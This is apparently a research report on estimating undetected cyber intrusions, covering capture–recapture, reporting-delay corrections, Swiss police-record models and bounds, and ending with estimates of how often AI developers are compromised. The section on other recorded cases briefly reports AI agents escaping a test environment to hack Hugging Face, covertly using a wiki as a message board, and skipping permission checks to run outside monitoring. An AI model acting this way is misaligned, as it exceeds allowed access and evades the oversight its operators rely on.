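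They then simulated 10,000 sets of data resembling the British lists, with a true dark figure of 8,432. Silverman's procedure gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true figure only 39% of the time. Keeping every pair term raised this to 94%, but on the real data it widened the interval for the total to about 6,200–20,800. None of the procedures they tried was reliable when there was also dependence among three lists.

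Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, had reported some of these weaknesses a few months earlier. The paper found that a small proportion of possible models gave rather different answers, and that all the existing methods showed instabilities on real data, some of them dramatic. Silverman proposed a new procedure, but Whitehead and colleagues rejected that too, partly because it also ignores dependence among three lists. Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied to the critics in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Two of those colleagues, Cruyff and van der Heijden, also worked on the Dutch ransomware study.

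Binette and Steorts tested the method where the true total was known. They took one list, such as the 94 potential victims known to British local authorities, and estimated its length from how its members overlapped on the other lists. In 11 such tests, the best procedure's 95% intervals contained the true length 90% of the time and the worst's 60%. Estimates were typically too low. These results are better than critics would lead one to expect, but everyone in such a test is on at least one list, so the tests can't show how well the method accounts for people whom no organisation ever meets. For those people, the researchers calculated the likely error mathematically. If three-quarters of cases are unseen and their chances of being listed vary moderately, estimates from three lists are about half the true total, and using up to six lists hardly helps.

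*Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK*, a 2025 review for the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, still calls the method the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the overall number of victims. The review isn't neutral, because it comes from the Rights Lab at the University of Nottingham, where Silverman was working in 2019.

Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known victims over time instead of estimating the hidden ones. That requires the ratio of known to hidden cases to stay roughly constant, as Quetelet assumed for crime, which is unlikely for intrusions. Their criticism of the narrow intervals is harder to answer, and it also applies to the Dutch ransomware estimates.

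### Would it work for espionage?

Of the three Dutch lists, only the one from leak sites did not depend on victims asking someone for help. Espionage has no such list because spies don't publish their victims. The nearest substitute is evidence from the spies' own equipment, such as the network traffic Netresec used to identify SolarWinds victims, but it exists only for particular campaigns.

The remaining lists aren't independent. An intelligence agency that spots an intrusion may warn the victim, which then hires a response firm. The firm may share technical details with the agency and other firms, helping them all find more victims of the same campaign. Each step increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Whitehead and colleagues similarly say that closer cooperation between agencies would undermine the method when it is used to estimate slavery.

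Victims of one campaign tend to come to light together, which would make the usual intervals far too narrow.

Security firms also tend to leave victims' names out of their published reports. If one firm describes "a European defence contractor" and an agency describes "a manufacturer in a NATO country", outsiders can't tell whether they mean the same company. Treating uncertain pairs as different cases raises the estimate. With 40 cases on one list, 30 on another and 12 true matches, the formula gives 100, but if a researcher recognises only four of the matches, it gives 300. Missed matches could in principle offset the effect of shared leads, but nobody would know whether they had.

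The largest problem is that capture–recapture leaves out intrusions nobody detects when every list depends on detection. Suppose spies carry out 100 compromises, of which only 40 are detected. Two independent lists each contain 20 of those 40, with 10 on both. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is correct for the detected compromises but omits the other 60. The method has estimated the number of detected compromises (*N* × *d*), not the total (*N*). It can therefore help estimate how many detected intrusions victims keep quiet about, but not how many go unnoticed. The study behind the 99% dark rate for Swiss companies contrasts its model with capture–recapture, and the model treats discovery as a separate step for this reason.

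### Who could match the lists

A confidential study could avoid the problem of missing names. The most useful lists would be a national cybersecurity agency's files, the client records of several response firms combined into one list, and confidential reports to regulators. Insurance claims would add little. The agency's files would matter most, because intelligence work can find intrusions that the victims have missed.

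The agency already holds the most sensitive list, so it could do the matching itself, but response firms might not want to give it their clients' names. A national statistics office would be more neutral, but some of its staff would need security clearance. Slavery researchers already do something similar. Silverman says that a trusted individual often links the records and may reveal no details, and that the New Orleans lists reached the statistician labelled only A to H. The Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review recommends linking records in a secure environment and removing the identities before analysis.

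To hide victims' identities from the person matching the lists, each organisation could replace company registration numbers with codes made using a shared secret key. The same company would get the same code on every list, so someone without the key could count the matches but not identify the companies. With three lists, that person would only have to release seven counts, one for each combination of lists on which a company could appear.

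The organisations would need to record where each case came from. Britain's Home Office now merges several referrals of the same slavery victim into one record, and the review points out that this destroys the information about overlap. An agency that merged a regulator's report with its own file would also lose that information.

For espionage, the record should also show who tipped off whom. Suppose an agency has 150 cases, the response firms have 60, and 20 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 450 cases. If 10 of the 20 victims called in a firm only because the agency had warned them, those 10 should be removed from the firms' list, which leaves 50 cases and 10 matches and raises the estimate to 750. Some of the 10 might have found the spies without the warning, so the number of compromises that could have appeared on these lists would probably be between 450 and 750, before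 allowing for sampling error and differences in how well the spies hid.

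## Estimating intrusions that nobody has detected

Capture–recapture misses compromises that nobody has detected. Some of these will be discovered later, since investigators often find intruders months or years after the break-in. Others never will be, perhaps because the spies covered their tracks or the victim deleted its old logs. Analysts can estimate the number of late discoveries fairly well from how long past cases took to discover. They have no such data for compromises that are never discovered, so any estimate of those depends heavily on assumptions.

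### Correcting for reporting delay

Suppose a database contains 30 compromises from last spring, and older cases show that 40% of the compromises that ever become public have normally done so by this age. The estimate for last spring is then 30 / 0.4 = 75, so another 45 should surface later. In general,

estimated cases = known cases / share normally known by that age

Epidemiologists developed corrections like this in the 1980s for AIDS cases, which often reached the official statistics late. If the true number for last spring is 75, chance alone could put the known count anywhere from about 22 to 38, and the estimate from 54 to 96. The estimates are least reliable for the most recent months, because few of their cases have surfaced. If only 5% of a month's cases have surfaced, 3 known cases give an estimate of 60, but 2 would give 40 and 4 would give 80.

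The share is hard to estimate because, among last year's compromises, an analyst can see only delays of less than a year or so. The slower cases haven't surfaced yet, so averaging all the known delays makes reporting look faster than it is. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, avoid this by estimating the longest delays first, from cases old enough to show them, and then progressively shorter ones.

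Suppose, as a simple example, that by the end of 2025 the public knows of 100 compromises from 2023, 80 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. Of the 100 from 2023, 50 became public in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. If compromises from later years follow the same pattern, the public now knows of 80% of those from 2024 and 50% of those from 2025. Dividing the counts by these shares gives an estimate of 100 compromises in each year, even though the raw count fell by half from 2023 to 2025.

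Sangari and Dallal, who also worked on the comparison with insurance claims, found a similar effect in US data up to the end of 2018. The raw counts had fallen in recent years, but the corrected counts rose from 2016. The delays also fell into two groups. Sangari and Dallal think companies discover 8% to 18% of incidents almost at once and take much longer to find and disclose the rest. Marriott's breach, for example, dates from 2014, but the company didn't report it until 2018.

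The size of the correction was less certain than its direction. The researchers used the counts known at the end of 2017 to predict what those counts would be a year later, and their predictions for the latest months were too low. When they repeated the test a year later, most of their predictions were too high, although those for the latest months were close.

Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, got better results with a model that lets the number of reports vary with both the month of the breach and the reporting delay. They used the Identity Theft Resource Center's list of breaches and reported their results in dollars, at $4.35 million a breach. Converted back into breaches, their figures imply that 1,309 breaches from 2022 were public by the end of that year. The model predicted that another 413 would become public, for a total of 1,722, but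 the actual number was 372, for a total of 1,681. These counts don't fit the paper's description of its data, which mentions only 859 breaches over six years, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the totals.

Xu and colleagues left out every breach that took more than a year to surface, so their test doesn't cover the slowest cases. This is a serious gap for espionage. Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware went undiscovered for an average of 393 days, and the same cutoff would exclude many of them.

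### When the delays themselves change

Any such correction goes wrong if reporting delays change and the analyst doesn't notice. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency*, examined changes in delays using the breach notifications that companies sent to the attorneys general of eight US states. After 2017, delays lengthened in California, Indiana and Maine, though not in Montana. Among breaches that affected more than 500 Californians, companies reported 65% of those from early 2012 within two quarters, but took three quarters to report the same share of those from late 2021. In Indiana, the time companies took to report 80% of small breaches rose from two quarters to four.

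Across the states, the share of breaches that companies reported in the same quarter they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. An analyst who knows of 15 breaches from the current quarter and still assumes a share of 30% would estimate a total of 50. If the true share is now 15%, the total is 100. Insurers' standard method, the chain ladder, assumes that reporting delays stay constant, so it can produce the same underestimate.

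After adjusting for the changing delays, Avanzi and colleagues found that the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose. The raw counts would have suggested a fall. In some periods, up to a quarter of all breaches surfaced only in the fourth or fifth quarter, so a low count in the first nine months may not mean that few breaches occurred.

They couldn't determine whether companies had become slower to discover breaches or slower to report them, because only Maine's records gave discovery dates, and those covered just three years. Their trend is also accurate only if the ratio of reported to actual breaches stayed constant within each state, much as Quetelet assumed for crime. To make that assumption more plausible, they used only years in which the state already required companies to notify its attorney general.

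Correcting for delay can't add cases that never surface. Suppose there were another 400 compromises in each year from 2023 to 2025 that nobody will ever discover. The known counts would still be 100, 80 and 50, and the delays would look the same. The corrected estimate would still be 100 a year, but the true number would be 500.

### Stolen data on sale before disclosure

Markets for stolen data provide another way to study how long breaches stay hidden. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) tracks offers made between 2020 and early 2025 to sell data from companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Criminals post these offers on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach. The paper compares the offers with 215 breaches that companies eventually disclosed.

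Offers began to rise about six months before disclosure. In the 148 cases with a clear peak, offers peaked a median of 16 weeks before the company disclosed the breach. Criminals can only sell real data after stealing it, so these breaches probably began even earlier. A breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software exposed data from 30 of the listed companies at the same time. The first companies disclosed it four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year.

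Brau and colleagues then looked for surges in offers without a later disclosure. They flagged a company if offers were more than three standard deviations above its own average in at least three of four consecutive weeks. They excluded surges within a year of a disclosed breach, which left 245 "shadow breaches".

The number of undisclosed breaches could be higher than 245, because only 81 of the 215 disclosed breaches produced a surge large enough to meet the same test. If undisclosed breaches met the test at the same rate, there would be about 650 of them (245 × 215 / 81), and companies would have disclosed about a quarter of all breaches.

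That calculation assumes that every surge reflects a real breach, but some sellers advertise old or non-existent data. Flagged companies' shares fell by an average of 3.5% relative to the market over the next five weeks, which suggests that at least some surges reflected real breaches. Companies may also have disclosed some of the later breaches after the period the data covers. Two of the five researchers work for Cyber Intelligence House, which supplied the data and sells dark-web monitoring.

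Some of the companies may not have known they had been breached. The researchers estimate that a company whose annual report mentioned dark-web or other cyber monitoring had a 42% chance of disclosing a breach, compared with 14% for other companies. Companies that monitor may differ in other ways, so this difference doesn't show that monitoring causes disclosure.

Spies normally keep what they steal, so counting dark-web offers would miss almost all espionage. The 16 weeks isn't a valid estimate of the delay for espionage either.

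### An offence and its discovery

To estimate compromises that never surface, an analyst has to model discovery itself:

chance of a record = chance of an offence × chance of discovery and reporting

As with detection and disclosure, the record alone can't separate the chance that a company is broken into from the chance that a victim appears in police files. If 1 company in 1,000 appears in the files, it could be that 1% of companies were broken into and 10% of those were recorded, or that 10% were broken into and 1% of those were recorded.

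*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) proposes separating the chance that a violation occurs from the chance that it is detected by fitting two equations at once. One relates the chance of a violation to the company's characteristics. The other relates the chance of detecting a violation to the characteristics of both the company and the agency that inspects it. Feinstein applied the method to safety violations at nuclear power plants and to tax evasion. It requires a list of everyone inspected, including those with clean results, because otherwise the analyst can't distinguish a company that inspectors cleared from one they never visited.

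A government could randomly assign 200 networks to each of two teams of investigators to search for spies. Suppose team A finds spies in 20 networks and team B in 10. Random assignment makes the two groups of networks similar, so team A is probably about twice as likely as team B to find spies in a compromised network. The results don't show what share of the compromised networks team A finds. If it finds all of them, 10% of the networks are compromised, but if it finds only half, 20% are.

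To determine the level, the analyst needs either outside information or an assumption about the form of the equations. The government could get some of this information by planting 40 harmless test intrusions. If team A found 20 of them, its detection rate would be about 50%, and the estimated share of compromised networks would be 20%. Real spies may hide better than the testers, and then the true share would be higher.

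Economists who study price-fixing have instead estimated the chance of discovery from how long cartels last. If a cartel's chance of ending is the same each year, that chance is roughly one divided by the average lifetime, so an average of seven years implies about 14%. In the work that Bellert and colleagues review, Bryant and Eckard estimated in 1991 that US cartels had a 13% to 17% chance of detection in a given year, and Combe and colleagues later found about 13% for cartels in the EU. At 15% a year, a cartel would have a 44% chance of escaping detection for five years.

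Both studies used only cartels that the authorities eventually caught. Cartels that the authorities never catch presumably face a lower yearly risk of detection, so 13% to 17% is better treated as a maximum for cartels in general.

Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage has the same flaw. If the chance of discovery were constant over time, this median would mean that victims discover 87% of spies within a year. But the median would still be 122 days if, for every spy discovered, ten others were never found.

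### The estimates for two Swiss cantons

Bellert and colleagues extend Feinstein's idea to police records, where nobody has inspected the companies. Their paper is a preliminary draft from January 2026, and no later version appears to be public, so the results may change.

The data cover nearly all the companies registered in St Gallen from 2016 to 2023 and in Zug from 2016 to 2024, and show for each month whether a company reported a cyber offence to the police. Companies made 1,285 reports in St Gallen and 360 in Zug. In an average month, 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug made a report.

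The researchers separate offences from reporting by using instruments, which are factors that change either the chance of an offence or the chance of a report, but not both. If a new law makes companies more likely to report but has no effect on criminals, any rise in recorded offences after the law must come from reporting. The instruments for offences are the pandemic period of home working, whether the company is a retailer and whether it sells online. A second version of the model adds company size. The instruments for reporting are stock-market listing, legal form, an EU and a Swiss reporting law, and details of where the company is registered. A report in the previous year can affect both probabilities.

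| Canton and model | Companies affected per month | Companies affected per year, if months are independent | Share of offences in police records |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Gallen, without company size | 17.9% | 91% | 0.17% |
| Zug, without company size | 9.8% | 71% | 0.10% |
| St Gallen, with company size | 10.8% | 75% | 0.28% |
| Zug, with company size | 2.4% | 25% | 0.43% |

The draft does not give the yearly figures. They come from assuming that an offence in one month does not change the chance of one in the next, so 17.9% a month becomes 1 − 0.821¹², or 91% a year. The yearly figures would be lower if the same companies suffer offences repeatedly, and one company did report 134 incidents. Even so, a rate near 90% is hard to believe for successful intrusions, since the most common company size in St Gallen is one employee. It would be easier to believe if it included every fraudulent message.

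### What determines the Swiss result

An instrument, like the comparison between two search teams, reveals only relative differences. It can show that retailers suffer twice as many offences as other companies, but not whether the rates are 1% and 2% or 10% and 20%. The Swiss model estimates the absolute rates from the assumed shape of its equations. It adds up a company's risk factors and assumes that each one moves the company the same distance along a bell curve.

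Suppose one risk factor doubles the rate of offences. If it raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the shape of the curve implies that a second factor will raise it to 3.7%. If it raises the rate from 10% to 20%, a second factor will raise it to 34%. The police see only a tiny fraction of the offences in either case. If the recorded rate starts at 0.01% in both cases, the two factors together raise it to 0.037% in the first and 0.034% in the second. The model's estimate depends on that small difference to distinguish between true rates a factor of ten apart. It also depends on the assumption that the pandemic, being a retailer and selling online all have the same effect.

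The resulting uncertainty is large. For a company in Zug with no risk factors and no recent report, the 95% interval for the first model's constant term corresponds to a monthly rate of 0.9% to 28%. The draft also gives intervals for the average rate, but those match the spread of predictions across companies, so they don't measure how uncertain the average is.

The model can also go wrong if an instrument affects both probabilities. If retailers suffered three times as many offences as other companies and were also twice as likely to report them, police records would show six times as many offences per retailer. The model assumes that being a retailer has no effect on reporting, so it would attribute the whole difference to crime. Stock-market listing could cause the opposite error, because listed companies may attract more criminals as well as report more often.

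As an instrument for reporting, the model uses registration in another canton, and it treats companies registered elsewhere as more likely to report. But these companies, which account for 74% of the incidents in St Gallen, are in the data only if they have reported an offence. The link between registration and reporting therefore comes partly from how the researchers assembled the data.

Bellert and colleagues tested whether their instruments affect only one of the two probabilities. A test value above 6.63 counts against that assumption, and theirs ranged from 31 to 145, so they advise caution about the estimates. The method worked on simulated data, estimating an offence rate of 72.7% when the true rate was 72.1%. But the simulated instruments satisfied the assumptions by design, and about 60% of the simulated subjects had a recorded offence, compared with 0.03% of companies per month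 in St Gallen.

The dark rate of more than 99% is therefore not a suitable estimate for espionage. Most of the recorded offences were fraud. In Swiss crime statistics for 2023, which also cover individuals, obtaining data without authorisation was only about 4% of digital offences.

The Swiss dark rate need not conflict with the much lower one for Dutch ransomware. For attacks on large Dutch companies, the lists used by Meurs and colleagues imply a dark rate of nearly 60%, or about 30% with the recalculated total. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, and the lists included more than police records. The Swiss model also tries to include offences that nobody noticed, which capture–recapture leaves out. Most of the Swiss companies are tiny, and company size alone could explain much of the gap. The police knew of only about 13% of the recalculated total for small Dutch companies,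 which implies a dark rate of 87%, although that estimate is unreliable.

### Giving a range instead of one number

When the data aren't enough to determine the number of intrusions, an analyst can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data under stated assumptions. Bellert and colleagues cite two uses of bounds in criminology. Manski and Pepper used them to study the effect of the death penalty on murder, and Fé used them to allow for victims who misreport crimes in the Crime Survey for England and Wales.

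The table uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations. Fifty of them call in investigators, who find spies in 10. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| Added assumption | Share of the 1,000 that are compromised |
|---|---|
| The 10 findings are correct | 1% to 100% |
| The investigators found at least half of the compromises among the 50 | 1% to 97% |
| The other 950 are compromised no more often than the 50 | 1% to 40% |
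| The other 950 are compromised at least a quarter as often as the 50 | 6% to 40% |

The assumption in the third row narrows the range most. It is reasonable if organisations call in investigators when something looks wrong, because those that don't call them in would then have less reason to suspect an intrusion. It fails if the organisations with the weakest monitoring are also the easiest to break into, because they would be compromised more often and be less likely to notice. Without this assumption, the data rule out almost nothing, as the second row shows.

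Better data can replace some of these assumptions. If a government chose the 50 organisations at random, the analyst would not have to assume anything about how the other 950 differ from them. If searches that catch at least half of all compromises found spies in 10 of the 50, the estimated share of organisations compromised would be between 20% and 40%. Allowing for chance in the selection would widen that range to about 10% to 67%.

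## Estimating how often AI developers are compromised

Few compromises of AI developers are public. From January 2022 to early December 2026, there appears to be only one publicly known case of a hostile outsider breaking into the internal systems of OpenAI or Anthropic and taking research secrets. An estimate has to start from that case and a few others that meet only some of these criteria.

### The OpenAI forum

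Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest work. The hacker copied details of how the company designs its AI but didn't reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. The public found out about 15 months later, on 4 July 2024, when the *New York Times* published an account from two people familiar with the incident.

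OpenAI's executives decided not to announce the 2023 breach because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the police either, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government (Fortune, 2024).

Neither reason concerns the value of what the hacker took. OpenAI was a private company, so it had no duty to tell investors, and design secrets aren't personal data. The belief that no government was involved was OpenAI's own, and the police couldn't check it because OpenAI didn't contact them. A confidential government count for 2023 would probably have left the case out too.

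### Other cases on the record

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because it was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). According to Bloomberg, as retold in *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (techyes, 2026), the group guessed the model's online location using details from an earlier breach of Mercor, a company that makes AI training data, and one member already had some access through contract work.

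Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers what looks like the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) adds that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or entered the company's core networks.

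Two other cases involve employees. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The engineer has been charged but not convicted. A Google engineer began copying files about the company's AI systems in 2022. Prosecutors announced charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. Neither case is a compromise in the sense used here, because an employee who abuses legitimate access is not an outsider.

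In September 2026, the public learned that researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had used Claude to break into OpenAI. They reached private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that the team had three people. Their success suggests that a well-funded intelligence service could also have broken in, though it doesn't show that one did.

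*OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed its models' part in this on 21 July 2026, and Hugging Face published a 23-page account about a week later, according to Fortune (2026). This was a real compromise of an AI company, but no state or criminal ordered it.

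| Case | Type | What the intruder or employee got | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Outside intrusion | Discussions of AI designs | *New York Times* | About 15 months after staff were told |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Through suppliers | Use of a restricted model | Press | Weeks |
| Google AI files, from 2022 | Employee | Trade secrets | Prosecutors | Almost two years |
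| OpenAI meeting room, 2026 | Employee (charge) | Unclear | FBI and OpenAI | Two weeks or less from discovery |
| OpenAI code, 2026 | Security test | Access to private code | Press | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Another developer's AI | Access to internal systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Weeks or less |

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of doing this to Claude through large networks of accounts. It also reports that Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*, a misconfigured website also revealed an unreleased model. All of these exposed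 valuable information without an intrusion.

For nearly all of this period, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to report material incidents to the SEC. Anthropic applied for a Nasdaq listing in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its shares began trading in mid-November 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have gone public. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta were publicly traded throughout, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in 2026.

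Large listed companies are harder to include in the count. Russian spies read Microsoft's corporate email in 2023 and 2024. Microsoft trains AI models, but it also sells office software to governments. Counting every compromise of such a company would include spying unrelated to AI, but companies rarely publish the details needed to count only the compromises that reached their AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so a compromise of either fairly clearly counts.

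### From one case to a yearly rate

Suppose each developer suffers compromises at an average rate of *r* a year, and each compromise independently becomes public with probability *q*. Observing several developers for several years gives a total of *T* firm-years. The number of public cases then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, with

expected public cases = *r* × *q* × *T*

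The chance of exactly *x* public cases is

e^(−*rqT*) × (*rqT*)^*x* / *x*!

and the chance that a developer suffers at least one compromise in a year, public or hidden, is 1 − e^(−*r*).

The formula for the public cases includes *r* and *q* only as the product *r* × *q*. A developer with one compromise a year and a *q* of 0.1 therefore produces the same public record, on average, as one with a compromise every four years and a *q* of 0.4. More years of public data wouldn't distinguish these two cases. This is the same identification problem that arises with overlapping lists.

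OpenAI and Anthropic together give about 10 firm-years from January 2022 to early December 2026. One case became public in that time, so *r* × *q* is about 0.1 a year, and *r* is about 1/(10*q*).

Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI and counting from 2023 would give about 20 firm-years. If no comparable intrusion into those three firms' AI work is public, there is still only one public case, and *r* = 1/(20*q*).

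| *q* | *r*, 10 firm-years | Yearly chance | *r*, 20 firm-years | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 22% | 0.125 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.03 | 3.3 | 96% | 1.7 | 81% |

Chance also makes an estimate from a single case very uncertain. After one observed event, the exact 95% confidence interval for a Poisson mean is 0.025 to 5.57. If *q* is 0.1, *r* is therefore between about 0.03 and 5.6 a year with 10 firm-years, and between 0.01 and 2.8 with 20. Even an analyst who knew *q* exactly could not tell whether a developer is compromised every few months or once in several decades.

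Which incidents to count is debatable. Treating the Mythos access as a compromise of Anthropic doubles the estimate of *r*, and adding the Hacktron test triples it. But security researchers generally want to publish what they find, and the people who used Mythos evidently didn't keep it secret, so both kinds of case have a much higher *q* than espionage does. Including them and then dividing by the *q* for espionage would greatly overstate the total.

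Reporting delay has the opposite effect. If cases like the OpenAI one take about 15 months to become public, an intrusion at either of the two developers in the last 15 months wouldn't be public yet. Excluding those months removes 2.5 of the 10 firm-years and raises *r* by a third.

The rate has probably changed as well. In early 2022 few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI or Anthropic, and by 2026 governments treated their models as strategic assets. If the rate had doubled every year from 2022 to 2026, the 2026 rate would be about 2.6 times the five-year average. An average *r* of 0.25 would then mean a rate of 0.65 in 2026, or a 48% chance of at least one compromise that year instead of 22%.

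Compromises at different developers may not be independent, either. OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the same kinds of suppliers, and spies who break into one supplier may reach several developers at once. The intervals above don't account for this, so they are too narrow.

### What share would become public?

The estimate depends mostly on *q*. The arithmetic at the start of this report helps here because people can dispute each part of it separately. The table combines three sets of assumptions, all based on judgement, about detection (*d*), disclosure (*s*) and exposure by outsiders (*e*).

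| Assumptions | *d* | *s* | *e* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive spies, silent firms | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Watchful firms, curious press | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

Company size is one reason to think *q* is high. In the insurance data, the largest companies had public incidents about as often as they made claims. AI developers also attract more journalists than most companies of any size, and their employees talk to reporters. Reporters revealed both the forum intrusion and the Mythos access.

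Developers are also investing in detection. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports that describe some of its security failures, and as a listed company it now has to report material incidents.

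These arguments apply better to crude intrusions than to espionage. The insurance data contain little spying. Companies also omit from their risk reports what they consider too sensitive to publish. The Next Web notes that Anthropic removed one incident from its August report entirely, although, according to a Claude model's review of the draft, the company could have published a version of it. Former intelligence officers may help a developer find spies but may also be more inclined to keep the discovery secret.

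Leaks depend heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about an intrusion has a 0.5% chance of telling a journalist within a year. If 400 employees know, the chance that at least one talks is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ = 87%

If only ten people know, it is 5%. OpenAI told its whole staff about the forum breach, but the story still took more than a year to become public. A developer that found a foreign intelligence service in its network would probably tell far fewer people, perhaps on the FBI's advice. The one case on record may have become public because it was the kind of breach a company feels able to discuss at a staff meeting.

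An employee can also leak only what the company has found. According to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed the protections for its model weights against cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws out of scope, and said that no leading developer meets the standard of protecting against them. A company that can't stop such attackers will probably also have trouble detecting them, although the two abilities are different.

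Other incidents in the same report show how Anthropic tends to learn of problems. An AI agent working for an employee started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's automated monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which spies copying files would not do. On the platforms that outside contractors used, a single setting switched off both the filters against biological misuse and the record of what the filters would have caught for eleven months. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered problems of this kind.

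OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It published its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in within the month. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept quiet for weeks about its agents using the wiki as a message board. In both cases outsiders owned the affected systems and could have gone public first, which gave OpenAI a reason to disclose. It wouldn't have that reason if someone quietly stole its own research.

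The evidence makes a *q* of 0.4 believable for clumsy or boastful intruders. For state espionage, 0.03 to 0.2 is easier to defend, because even after the SolarWinds campaign was exposed, at most about a quarter of its private victims came forward, and few laws would force an AI developer to announce a theft of research secrets, or even of weights. The 3% figure from the insurance study matches the bottom of this range only by coincidence, since it mainly describes very small businesses.

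### When no theft of weights is public

No intruder is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading developer's closed model. (The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, but Meta had already given them to approved researchers, so nobody needed to break in.) Unless *q* is fairly high, the lack of public cases doesn't show that such thefts are rare.

Suppose spies steal weights from OpenAI and from Anthropic once every two years on average. That makes five expected thefts in 10 firm-years. The chance that none of them has become public is

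e^(−5*q*)

which is 14% for a *q* of 0.4, 61% for 0.1 and 86% for 0.03. In the last two cases an empty public record is what we should expect.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on *r*. With no public cases, the 95% interval for their expected number ends at 3.69, so the limit is 3.69/(10*q*). That is 0.9 thefts per developer per year if *q* is 0.4, and 3.7 if *q* is 0.1. It was already implausible that spies steal a company's weights every three or four months, so at a *q* of 0.1 the public record rules out almost no plausible rate.

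If OpenAI was right about its hacker, there are also no public cases of any state espionage against the two developers, so these limits apply to all of it. But *q* may well be higher for weights than for research secrets. A large model's weights take up far more storage than research notes, and Anthropic caps how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access. Copying messages from a staff forum triggers neither protection. A thief who used stolen weights openly might also reveal the theft, though a government could run the model in secret.

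This last kind of evidence is ambiguous because developers can also copy a product through its normal interface. If a Chinese developer releases a model that behaves much like Claude, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer trained it on Claude's answers or on something an intruder took.

### Borrowing rates from other companies

Since the record for AI developers is so sparse, an analyst might start from technology companies as a whole. At least three large US technology companies, Microsoft, HPE and F5, have reported state-backed intrusions to the SEC since the rule took effect in December 2023. All three are among the roughly 70 technology companies in the S&P 500. Over three years, those 70 companies make up 210 firm-years, so the public rate is about 0.014 per company per year. Dividing by a *q* of 0.1 gives an *r* of 0.14, or a 13% chance that a given company is compromised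 at least once in a year.

At that public rate, we would expect 0.14 public cases at OpenAI and Anthropic over their combined 10 firm-years, so having none doesn't show that they are safer than other technology companies. Even if spies compromised them ten times as often, with the same *q*, there would be a 24% chance of no public cases.

Surveys and official estimates give rates that don't depend on which intrusions become public. The Australian estimate implies a rate of 3.4% a year for large manufacturers, and roughly a quarter of all German firms in Bitkom's survey traced at least one incident, digital or physical, to a foreign intelligence service. If victims notice only 40% of state-backed intrusions, the Australian rate rises to about 8.5% a year.

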